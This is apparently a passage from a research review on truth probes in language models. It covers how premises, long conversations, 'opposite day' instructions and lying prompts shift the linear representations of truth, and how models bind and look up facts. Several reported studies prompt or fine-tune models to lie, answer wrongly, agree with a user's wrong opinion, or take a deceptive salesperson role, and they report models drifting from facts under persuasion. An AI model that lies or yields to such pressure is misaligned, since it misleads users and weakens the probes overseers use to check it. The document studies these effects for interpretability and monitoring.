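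| Llama 2 13B, EntailmentBank | no | 0.93 | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| Llama 2 13B, EntailmentBank | yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, SNLI | no | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 7B, SNLI | yes | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B, SNLI | no | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 13B, SNLI | yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Probes trained without premises still used them well when tested. On SNLI, they reached an accuracy of 0.85 or more. This is hard to explain by giveaways in the wording of the hypotheses alone, because the probes' average outputs also rose after supporting premises and fell after contradicting ones. Mass-mean probes did about as well. When trained without premises, CCR, which uses no labels, reached only 0.63 on EntailmentBank in the 7B model but 0.94 in the 13B model.

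The same probes also responded to text that should not matter. For probes trained without premises, E1 and E2 were mostly close to 1, so an irrelevant premise typically moved the output about as far as a relevant one. In the 13B model, random letters had nearly twice the effect of facts that settle the question. Training with premises roughly halved the scores in the 7B model and reduced them further in the 13B model on EntailmentBank. The larger model was not consistently better than the smaller one.

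Some of the E2 errors on EntailmentBank may be legitimate responses. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of the "unrelated" premises is that clouds and dust block visible light, which a careful reader might take into account. E2 was about as high on SNLI, where this explanation doesn't apply because the unrelated premises describe a different picture.

### What a denied premise does

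On EntailmentBank, the probes trained with premises nearly match the pattern for conditional belief, with E3 near 0 and E4 at 1 or above. On SNLI, they fall between the conditional and marginal patterns. The SNLI logistic regression probe trained without premises at layer 13 of the 7B model fits neither pattern. It gave entailed hypotheses an average of 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.75 after a denied one, compared with 0.50 for hypotheses alone. Schouten and colleagues suspect that this probe had partly learned the giveaways in SNLI's wording.

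A low E4 on SNLI is also weak evidence for marginal belief. The model has no independent information about what picture A shows, so if it weighed the premise by its own belief in it, the premise should have little effect. A likelier explanation is that mentioning a scene has an effect even when the prompt rejects the description. Someone told that "four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description may suspect that only the number is wrong, and so consider wet children more likely than in a random picture. They have learned that somebody rejected the description, which is more informative than learning only that it is false. The probe might also respond to words that the premise and hypothesis share, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

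### The search for a prior belief

If a model kept its prior beliefs separate from its response to context, a probe at some layer might classify hypotheses accurately while ignoring the premises. In Llama 2 7B, Schouten and colleagues found that premises changed the probes' output at every layer where the probes did better than chance. They take this to suggest that language models do not represent prior beliefs fully independently of context.

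The result applies only to the directions these methods find, and neither form of training selects for probes that ignore premises. Training on hypotheses alone includes no premises, and training with affirmed premises favors probes that use them. The same layer could contain a direction that keeps the prior belief without either procedure finding it. The two forms of training produced different directions, and Schouten and colleagues propose looking for a subspace in which different directions correspond more closely to prior, marginal and conditional belief.

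In the later layers of OLMo 7B, instruction tuning shifted the balance of errors from E3 towards E4 for probes trained without premises. Their outputs depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise than those of probes on the original model. This would be expected if instruction tuning teaches a model to accept what its prompt asserts, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

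### Moving a premise inside the model

The results so far show that a premise changes the position of a hypothesis along the truth direction. They do not show that the premise's own position along that direction has anything to do with it. To test this, Schouten and colleagues left the text of the prompt alone and changed the activations of Llama 2 13B:

1. They took a truth direction from a probe trained with premises on EntailmentBank.
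2. While the model processed a prompt with affirmed premises, they moved the activations at each premise's verdict word and the following full stop towards "false". They did this in layers 8 to 14. The size of the change was always the distance between the average true and the average false activation.
3. They let the model process the hypothesis as usual and used the same direction to measure its probability.

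Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. The mass-mean and CCR directions had larger effects than the logistic regression direction, although logistic regression gave the most accurate probes. Marks and Tegmark had found the same advantage for mass-mean directions on single statements in this model.

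The rise for contradicted hypotheses is the most informative result, because every hypothesis should have become less probable if attention had only copied some of the premise's "falseness" to later tokens. Since the effect had opposite signs, the model must have combined the premise's position along the direction with the relation between the two sentences. The direction therefore seems to play a part in inference, and so to partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion.

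The intervention still has a modest effect compared with changing the text. For the mass-mean probe at layer 15, writing "incorrect" instead of "correct" after the premises lowered the average for entailed hypotheses from 0.85 to 0.59. The intervention produced well under half of that drop, so the model probably transmits much of the information about the premise in other ways. A random direction of the same length would have been a useful control.

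### Is the fault in the model or in the probe?

Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that calling the output of current truth probes a model's belief would misdescribe the model. They acknowledge that the probes could be at fault, but argue that using several methods makes it less likely that a defect in one of them explains the results. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) likewise notes that if even the best set of probes is far from coherent, the model may have no beliefs about the claims, or the probes may have failed to detect them. The methods Schouten and colleagues compared are also similar in that all are linear, take their activations from the same full stop and learn from the same prompts.

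At layer 14 of the 7B model, training with premises lowered the E1 of logistic regression on EntailmentBank from 0.89 to 0.43. The model and its activations were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the probe. But E1 is relative to the average premise effect, which grew from about 0.25 to about 0.40. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that scrambled premises moved the output by 0.22 before and 0.17 after. The training thus seems to have mainly strengthened the response to relevant premises and done much less to remove the response to scrambled ones. That is unsurprising, since neither form of training included an irrelevant premise.

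The choice of layer can also make a coherent model look incoherent. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both. Layer choice explains less of the result here, because Schouten and colleagues searched all layers and also reported those with the lowest overall error scores. For logistic regression trained without premises on the 13B model, choosing the layer by overall error reduced E1 from 1.80 to 1.04 but also reduced accuracy from 0.93 to 0.63.

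The best evidence against the model comes from a baseline that uses no probe. Schouten and colleagues took the probabilities that the model itself gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect". On EntailmentBank, these probabilities had an E1 of 0.96 and an E2 of 0.90 for the 7B model, and 1.38 and 1.18 for the 13B model. Irrelevant premises therefore changed the models' own probabilities about as much as they changed the probes' outputs. This agrees with earlier findings that irrelevant text in a prompt makes language models' answers worse.

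However, a probe's response to irrelevant text may not be a fault. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue that false statements tend to occur together, so a model can predict text better if it tracks how truthful the text has been. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. When they had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks, the probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

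If a prompt calls a string of random letters a correct statement, a reader may reasonably trust its next verdict less. Requiring E1 and E2 to be zero ignores this. But it would be strange for such indirect evidence to count as much as a premise that settles the question. E1 and E2 also measure only the size of a change, so they cannot show whether irrelevant premises consistently pushed the outputs in the direction that distrust would predict.

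The errors therefore seem to have several sources, and the published scores are not enough to separate them cleanly. Whatever the source of the errors, the scores rule out treating the output of a probe trained on bare statements as a conditional belief. It is harder to say how much incoherence would be acceptable. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree and set no threshold, pointing out that people are not perfectly coherent either. They add that coherence alone would not identify a belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, citing the results of Schouten and colleagues among its reasons.

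### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the four error scores on models from 2025 or 2026. Two studies come close in different ways.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared relevant context with five kinds of irrelevant context, from random characters to passages belonging to other statements. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B from 2025. For each statement, they subtracted the model's activation before a false completion from its activation before a true one, and measured how much context changed the angle and length of this vector.

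At the final layer, relevant context changed at least one of the two measures significantly more than irrelevant context did in 143 of 160 comparisons. This is more encouraging than E1 and E2 scores near 1, but a comparison counted if either measure passed. The angle alone passed in 24 of 40 comparisons in Llama 3.1 8B and only 4 of 40 in Qwen3 4B. Adarsh and colleagues also recalculated the vector in each condition, so their results do not show how a frozen probe's output would change.

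In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested coherence directly in 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the newest from March 2025. They trained one probe on single statements and another on sentences of the form "Given x, P"; both sets were about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each probe divides its probability between "true", "false" and "neither", with "neither" covering statements about invented things. The paper uses a logic in which "Given x, P" is true only if P is true and x is not false, so "Given x, P" cannot be more probable than P. Its probability is therefore a different quantity from P(H|Q), which can be higher than P(H).

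The logic imposes four such limits on the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four in any combination of model and topic. The violations were mostly small. In the median model, making a typical pair coherent required a change of about 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. Mass-mean probes were further from coherence than other probes. Part of the coherence may come from the training, since the labels for the "Given x, P" sentences followed the same logic.

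Irrelevant statements still affected whether models believed a claim. For each statement P that a model believed, Dies and colleagues took the statements x that the model did not reject and calculated the share for which "Given x, P" stayed above the threshold for belief. Most of these x concern a different city, medicine or word, so they should not affect belief in P. Yet the average share in the median model was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

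Some of this instability seems to come from the models themselves. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model's answers three times. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Their design leaves out premises that the model rejects, where conditional and marginal belief differ most, so it has no counterpart to E3 and E4.

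## How far can context change the representation of truth?

Schouten and colleagues placed a few sentences before each hypothesis. Chatbots usually work with longer contexts, such as detailed instructions, documents and whole conversations, and these can reverse a probe's output for some statements. This can happen because the statements' representations move along a fixed truth direction or because the direction itself rotates.

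### Moving along a direction and turning it

Suppose the true answer to a question has activation (2, 1) and the false answer has activation (0, 1). A probe with direction (1, 0) scores each answer by its first coordinate.

| | True answer | False answer | True minus false | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Halfway through a movement | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
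| After the movement | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| After a quarter turn | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |

If the answers move along the direction until they swap places, their activations are identical at the halfway point, and no probe could tell them apart there. If they instead rotate by a quarter turn, the original probe also fails, but a probe refitted to the new activations could read the truth from the second coordinate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about real models, where a truth probe can fail even though another linear probe could still recover the truth.

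If a context reverses the truth direction, the activations are the same as if the direction had stayed fixed and the two answers had swapped positions along it, so one pair of answers cannot show which happened. Other statements can help. If a context reverses the answers on one topic but not on others, the simplest explanation is that the direction stayed fixed and the answers on that topic moved.

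### Opposite day

The best evidence that context can change the representation of truth comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes".

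Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). Further sets covered the topic of a particular conversation, with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective conscious experiences. Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the probe's input was the activation at that word. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions. Its results on a set of questions add up to a margin score:

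margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. Lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin. Because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can make it negative even if the factual answer still scores higher on most questions.

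In the first experiment, a user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted model agrees and then gives two false answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Before the announcement, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to questions it had not seen in training. After the announcement, the separation was much weaker, and after the two false answers, it had reversed. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed too.

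Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had learned to detect the answer that the context called for, which in the training data was always the factual one. For the later experiments, they therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and still labeled the answers by whether they were factually true. A probe that detected the expected answer would get these questions wrong. This rules out one form of the confound, but the new probe could still rely on other signs that an answer suits its context.

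### Replayed conversations

The main experiments used two conversations. In one, a published exchange, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers presented the replies as its own.

By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions about its topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The margin for topic questions also became negative when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. Factuality became readable about a third of the way through the model's layers, and the pattern was similar from there on.

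The model's own answers changed as well. The table shows how often Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

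Results on general knowledge questions barely declined after either conversation. Results on questions about the model's identity were less stable and fell to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, which is not surprising because the character in it claims to be a god. Scoring the consciousness questions requires assuming that the model has no experiences, which philosophers dispute, so the chakras questions are the cleaner test.

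Some of the stability of the generic questions may arise because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified them in these same conversations. However, they did not select for a reversal on the topic questions, and the pattern is similar across layers, so the choice of layer is unlikely to have produced the contrast. The results therefore fit movement along a fixed direction. They do not exclude some rotation, because the margin only measures differences along the original probe's direction. True and false answers about chakras may also have come to differ in ways that this probe cannot detect.

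### A role or a change of mind?

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its knowledge has not changed. In one scripted conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Someone weighing the arguments would not change their mind each time.

The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions recovered much of its loss but did not become clearly positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. So a probe's output can change substantially while the model's answers stay much the same.

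Both stories had much weaker effects than the conversations. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the probe's output for related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model had a somewhat larger effect. One would expect weaker effects from fiction than from an assigned role, since a storyteller does not assert the events of the story. But there were only two stories, and they also differed from the conversations in topic and wording. Putting the same claims into a story and a conversation would be a better test.

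The stability of the generic questions does not count against the role-play explanation. A character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. For the disputed topics, the experiments found no signal that stayed the same across roles. (Experiments with assigned personas need not agree with these results, partly because some, such as those of von Klinski and colleagues, test single exchanges instead of roles that build up over a conversation.)

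Context can also change the positions that larger models state. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it by presenting information. Reading long political texts changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of stated positions, depending on the model, and doing research on the web changed between 1.7% and 10.8%. The smallest of these shifts could be ordinary variation between repeated answers.

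The models' actions changed too, though not always by the same amount. GPT-5's choices in tasks that implied a position shifted in 40.6% of cases after debate.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the relevant information in a text caused the shift. In a smaller set of cases with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time, whether or not the researchers had blanked out the 200 sentences closest in topic to each question. Across models and texts, hiding such sentences had no consistent effect. If a model were updating on evidence, removing the most relevant passages should usually reduce the shift. The text's overall slant may therefore matter more than its specific claims, although similarity of topic is only a rough guide to a sentence's value as evidence. Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, so we cannot tell from their results whether a model changed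 its judgement, adopted a new role or deferred to the other speaker.

Repeating an answer may change a probe's output. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then applied it to later turns without retraining. When the user simply asked again and the model kept its wrong answer, the probe's output rose for 79 of 80 questions. The output also rose on questions the probe had not seen in training, but four of the other five models did not show the effect on such questions. Repetition may therefore cause errors in studies of long conversations, but the effect has not been shown to be general.

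### Other models and methods

In the Gemma 3 family, the reversal over a conversation was somewhat weaker at 12 billion parameters than at 27 billion, and the 4-billion model showed little change. Larger models may adapt their representations more, or the smallest model may have been worse at following the conversation. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but Lampinen and colleagues could not test it on the conversations because, without any context, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The conversational result therefore comes only from Gemma 3 models.

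Training without labels did not help. The researchers ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. On the topic questions, most of these probes did better than chance in an empty context, but they were often at or below chance after a conversation. Many also did worse than chance on the generic questions after a conversation, unlike the supervised probes.

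The effect of steering, or adding a direction to the activations, could also reverse. The researchers found a direction at the position just before the answer that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding it in an empty context pushed the model towards "yes", but adding it after the chakras conversation pushed the model towards "no" on the chakras questions. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar with and without the conversation. An intervention tested in one long context therefore may not work in another.

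The steering test does not show that the model uses the direction found by the original probe, because that probe took its input from a later position, after the answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing. They also studied only a few conversations and concepts, and did not establish how the changes happen.

### Measuring a turn

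A fixed probe can show that something has moved, but measuring rotation requires finding a new direction in each context. Adarsh and colleagues did this separately for every statement. They gave a model four prompts, which told it to support or to refute the statement, with or without a relevant text. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counted as a "true" completion, and the other two combinations as "false". The statement's truth vector is the difference between the activations just before the two kinds of completion:

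v = a(true completion) − a(false completion)

With v₀ for the vector without context and v₁ for the vector with it, the two measures are

θ = arccos[(v₁ · v₀) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₀‖)]

relative magnitude = ‖v₁‖² / ‖v₀‖²

A pure rotation changes θ and leaves the relative magnitude at 1, while a stretch along the original direction changes only the relative magnitude. For example, if v₀ is (2, 0) and v₁ is (3, 0), θ is 0° and the relative magnitude is 9/4 = 2.25. The formula squares the lengths, so a value of 1.21 means context increased the distance by only 10%.

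The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. Three of the eight data subsets contained fact-checked claims about geography, politics and science, and one contained claims about films. Two more covered companies and proposed laws, and the last two came from a dataset called ConflictQA. The texts in one ConflictQA subset agree with what a language model would be expected to have learned, and the texts in the other contradict it.

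In all four models, the average angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply to a minimum, and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama and Mistral, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it began to fall around layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum between layers 20 and 25.

The first phase probably does not show a rotation. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular, and probes could barely read truth from the early layers. The angle never reached 0°, but this doesn't prove that context rotated a shared truth direction. Variation between individual statements would keep the average of their angles above zero even if the average vectors with and without context pointed the same way.

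At the final layer, context usually increased the distance between true and false completions in Llama. The relative magnitude was significantly above 1 in seven of the eight subsets and was largest, at 1.34, for texts that agreed with the model's knowledge. Results for the other models were mixed, with values as low as 0.85 for Mistral on political claims.

Texts that contradicted the model's knowledge consistently produced larger angles than texts that agreed with it. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen3, the angle for contradicting texts also rose again in the later layers. The contrast remains when random characters of the same length are the baseline. At the final layer, contradicting texts gave larger angles than random characters by 22° in Llama, 15° in Mistral, 7° in Qwen3 and 2° in SmolLM3. For agreeing texts, the differences were about 2°, 0.5°, −4° and −3°. Adarsh and colleagues suggest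 that the model's knowledge and the text support the same answer when they agree, and compete through the later layers when they conflict.

### A truth vector that doesn't depend on truth

Neither measure depends on whether the statement is true. The truth vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one. Changing the label therefore multiplies both v₀ and v₁ by −1, which doesn't change their lengths or the angle between them.

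For example, suppose "support" minus "refute" is (2, 0) without context and (1, 1) with it. If the statement is true, these are the two truth vectors, the angle between them is 45°, and the relative magnitude is 2/4 = 0.5. If the statement is false, both vectors change sign, to (−2, 0) and (−1, −1), and the angle and relative magnitude stay the same. Assigning the labels at random would give exactly the same main results for all eight subsets.

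The measures thus describe how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That difference may include the model's assessment of the statement, but a model with no such assessment would also have an angle and a relative magnitude. The larger angle for contradicting texts is a real effect of context, but it isn't evidence that a truth direction has turned. It makes sense that evidence against a statement would change how a model prepares to defend it.

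The analysis also includes only statements for which the model followed all four instructions. On the ConflictQA texts that agreed with the model's knowledge, Llama followed all four 69% of the time without context and 41% with it. The excluded cases may well be the ones where the text most influenced the answer.

The appendices partly fill the gap. One reports two more distances, from a true completion with context to a false one without it, and from a false completion with context to a true one without it. Changing a statement's label swaps these two values, so a difference between them could reveal an effect of truth. The two distances were mostly similar, for example 1.46 and 1.49 for Llama on agreeing texts, but they were 1.18 and 1.57 for SmolLM3 on geography.

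Another appendix reports probes trained to classify completions as true or false. The labels matter for these probes because a mass-mean direction is the average of the labelled truth vectors. Any part of the difference between supporting and refuting that is unrelated to truth has opposite signs for true and false statements, so it cancels out if there are equal numbers of both. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, which suggests that those layers contain information about truth. Adarsh and colleagues take the reasonable accuracy of the mass-mean probes as support for their measures, because both involve averaging over statements. But the probes average the vectors before comparing them, while θ compares each pair of vectors first and then averages the angles. The angle between the mass-mean directions with and without context would be a better measure of rotation, but the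 paper doesn't report it.

In the steering appendix, the researchers pushed activations along the mass-mean direction and counted how often a completion changed from true to false or from false to true. At the most effective layer and strength, nearly all completions changed in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM3. In Qwen3, the share ranged from 11% to 100%. The direction can therefore control the output, but a vector that merely made the model support every statement would also make some completions true and others false, and both changes would count as successes. To show that the direction represents truth, the researchers would need a single push that makes the model support true statements and refute false ones.

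### From honest to lying prompts

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B either to answer honestly or to lie about the same factual statements. For each layer, they used the labels to calculate a mass-mean direction under each instruction. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

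The directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9 and were almost opposite in the late layers. This looks like the 90-degree rotation in the first example, followed by a second one. The result held for many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and when the prompt gave it a role with an incentive to deceive, such as a salesperson on commission. Within each condition, a refitted classifier could still separate true from false statements.

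However, two fixed directions could produce the same pattern. Suppose that one coordinate represents whether the statement is true and the other represents the answer the model is about to give. The difference between true and false statements is then (1, a) under the honest instruction and (1, −a) under the instruction to lie, where a is the strength of the answer signal. The cosine between the two is

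(1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

In the early layers, where the model has not yet prepared an answer, a is 0 and the cosine is 1. When a reaches 1, the cosine is 0, and when a reaches 3, it is −0.8. The calculated direction turns a long way even though both coordinates keep their meaning, and a probe that used only the first coordinate would work in every layer under both instructions. This explanation requires the answer to be the opposite of the truth in the lying condition, and it always was, because Yang and colleagues excluded trials in which the model disobeyed.

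They also found the pattern in a task without any lying, in which the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. They conclude that models generally rotate a representation when they have to transform it. A growing answer signal would also explain this case, because a change of viewpoint swaps "left" and "right".

To look for causes, they replaced the outputs of single attention heads, the units of a layer's attention component, in the honest run with their averages from the lying run. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the model's answers. Replacing more of these heads had a larger effect on both the answers and the rotation, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost none. Yang and colleagues infer that the two changes have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation produces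 the lie. A truth probe trained on both conditions, with labels that follow the facts, would help decide between the two explanations. If one direction worked throughout the late layers, the representation of truth would not have rotated away.

### One direction for facts and passages

An instruction can affect the truth direction even if it adds no information about the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared statements presented alone with the same kind of statements preceded by a request to judge whether they were correct. The request significantly changed the geometry of the probes and could improve their transfer to other tasks that require recalling facts. A different direction in a new context therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's belief about the statement has changed.

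A probe can still work when the model has context to rely on. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to tasks that gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage. The tasks were science questions and yes/no questions with supporting passages, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and news articles with accurate and inaccurate summaries. The probes transferred to these tasks, so any rotation the passages caused did not make the original direction useless. Adding worked examples or a list of possible answers generally improved the probes' ranking.

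In several cases the examples improved the probe's ranking, measured by AUROC, but worsened its calibration, meaning that its probabilities matched the actual share of correct answers less closely.

In Bao and colleagues' test on exam questions without passages, probes performed almost identically whether the prompt contained five correct examples or two correct examples followed by three incorrect ones. By contrast, two false answers and an instruction were enough to reverse a probe in the opposite-day test. The instruction is one likely reason for the difference, since it makes the false answers part of a consistent task, while a mixture of right and wrong examples leaves it unclear how the model should answer next. The studies also differ in their models, layers and training data, so the comparison only suggests that the instruction matters.

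The probes transferred to passages, but they may have measured either the model's prior belief or its belief conditional on the passage. In the two question-answering tasks, the passages generally supported the answer that was also true in the world, so a probe that tracked prior knowledge could succeed without responding to the passage. The news summaries test reliance on the text better, because a model is less likely to already know the details of an article, but an inaccurate summary may also be less plausible even without the article. Applying a probe trained on bare statements, without retraining, to passages that contradict well-known facts would separate the two kinds of belief.

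## How does context reach the representation of a statement?

Attention carries information from a premise to the token where a probe takes its input. The question is what it carries and when. This short story combines the materials of several studies:

> Greg, a nurse, fills a jar with beer. Laura, a physicist, fills a cup with coffee.

If a story mentions both coffee and beer, a model judging the statement "The cup contains coffee" has to connect the cup with the coffee and not with the beer. Researchers call this binding.

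### Binding a fact to a person

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, treat the activation at a word as the sum of a vector for the word itself and a tag for what it belongs with:

"Greg" = vector for Greg + name tag 1
"nurse" = vector for nurse + job tag 1
"Laura" = vector for Laura + name tag 2
"physicist" = vector for physicist + job tag 2

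If a researcher exchanges the tags at "Greg" and "Laura" and leaves the rest alone, the model answers that Greg is the physicist.

Feng and colleagues searched for the part of the activations that holds the tags. They first moved the tags of two people to the midpoint between them, so that the model did no better than chance at matching people to attributes. They then shifted a name's activations in one direction and an attribute's in another, looking for pairs of directions that restored the correct answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tags. Swapping two people's activations within these dimensions also swapped their attributes in texts about three people, although the search had used only texts about two.

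A propositional probe uses these dimensions to turn activations into a list of facts:

1. At each token, linear classifiers check for a name, a country, a job or a food.
2. For each country, job or food they detect, the probe finds the name whose tag matches best.
3. It outputs the pair as a proposition, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Feng and colleagues trained the classifiers on simple template sentences in Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. They tested the probe on short stories and Spanish translations, each with six facts about two people. The score is the number of facts that are both decoded and correct, divided by the number that are decoded, correct, or both. If the probe decodes five facts correctly and gets one wrong, it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

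| Test | Model's own answers | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish translations, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

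The instruction to answer the opposite came before the text, so it could have altered every activation the probe used. It made the model's answers much less accurate but barely changed the probe's accuracy. The probe did worse on a stricter measure, which requires all six facts to be right. It met this standard in 55% of the short stories, compared with 93% for the model's normal answers, and in only 9% of the Spanish texts after the model had learned to answer wrongly.

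Both tests could be expected to change the model's answers but not how it read the text. Gender stereotypes may affect the reading too. When a text gave someone a gender that was unusual for their job, the probe and the model's answers both became less accurate, though the probe's accuracy fell less. The bias seems to affect both how the model binds the facts and how it answers questions about them.

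Interventions support the claim about the binding dimensions, but only decoding supports the claim that the decoded facts stay faithful. The probe also recovers what a text asserts, not whether the model accepts it. It would output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) for both a newspaper and a novel, and it has no output for "Greg is not a nurse". This may be why it withstood an instruction much like the one that reversed a truth probe in the opposite-day experiment. It takes its input from the words of the story, whereas that truth probe took its input from the answer.

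### Looking up what a character believes

Binding leaves open how the model finds the right fact when it needs it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. They found that the model labels characters, objects and contents by order of appearance and later uses the labels to look things up. They call each such retrieval a lookback. For the question "What does Laura believe the cup contains?", it works roughly as follows:

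1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Laura" and "cup" carry the labels "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of both labels, together with its own label, "second content".
3. The question brings further copies of the labels for Laura and the cup to the final token. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second content".
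4. Between layers 52 and 56, the final token uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

The best evidence for these steps is that copying a vector between runs on two stories can produce an answer that is wrong in both. Suppose a second story has the same people in the opposite order and different drinks. Laura fills a cup with tea, and then Greg fills a jar with milk, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first content. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from a run on such a story into a run on the original. After layer 56, the copy changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", because the vector held only the label "first content", which refers to beer in the original story.

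The model needs one more lookup when one character can see another's actions. If the story adds that Greg can observe Laura, the right answer to what Greg believes about the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying the added sentence's activations from such a story changed the model's answer in the same way in layers 10 to 23, and copying the question's activations did so after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were copied, which suggests that the model connects the sentence and the question in those layers. It is less clear what the model retrieves there, because stories with two characters are not enough to determine it.

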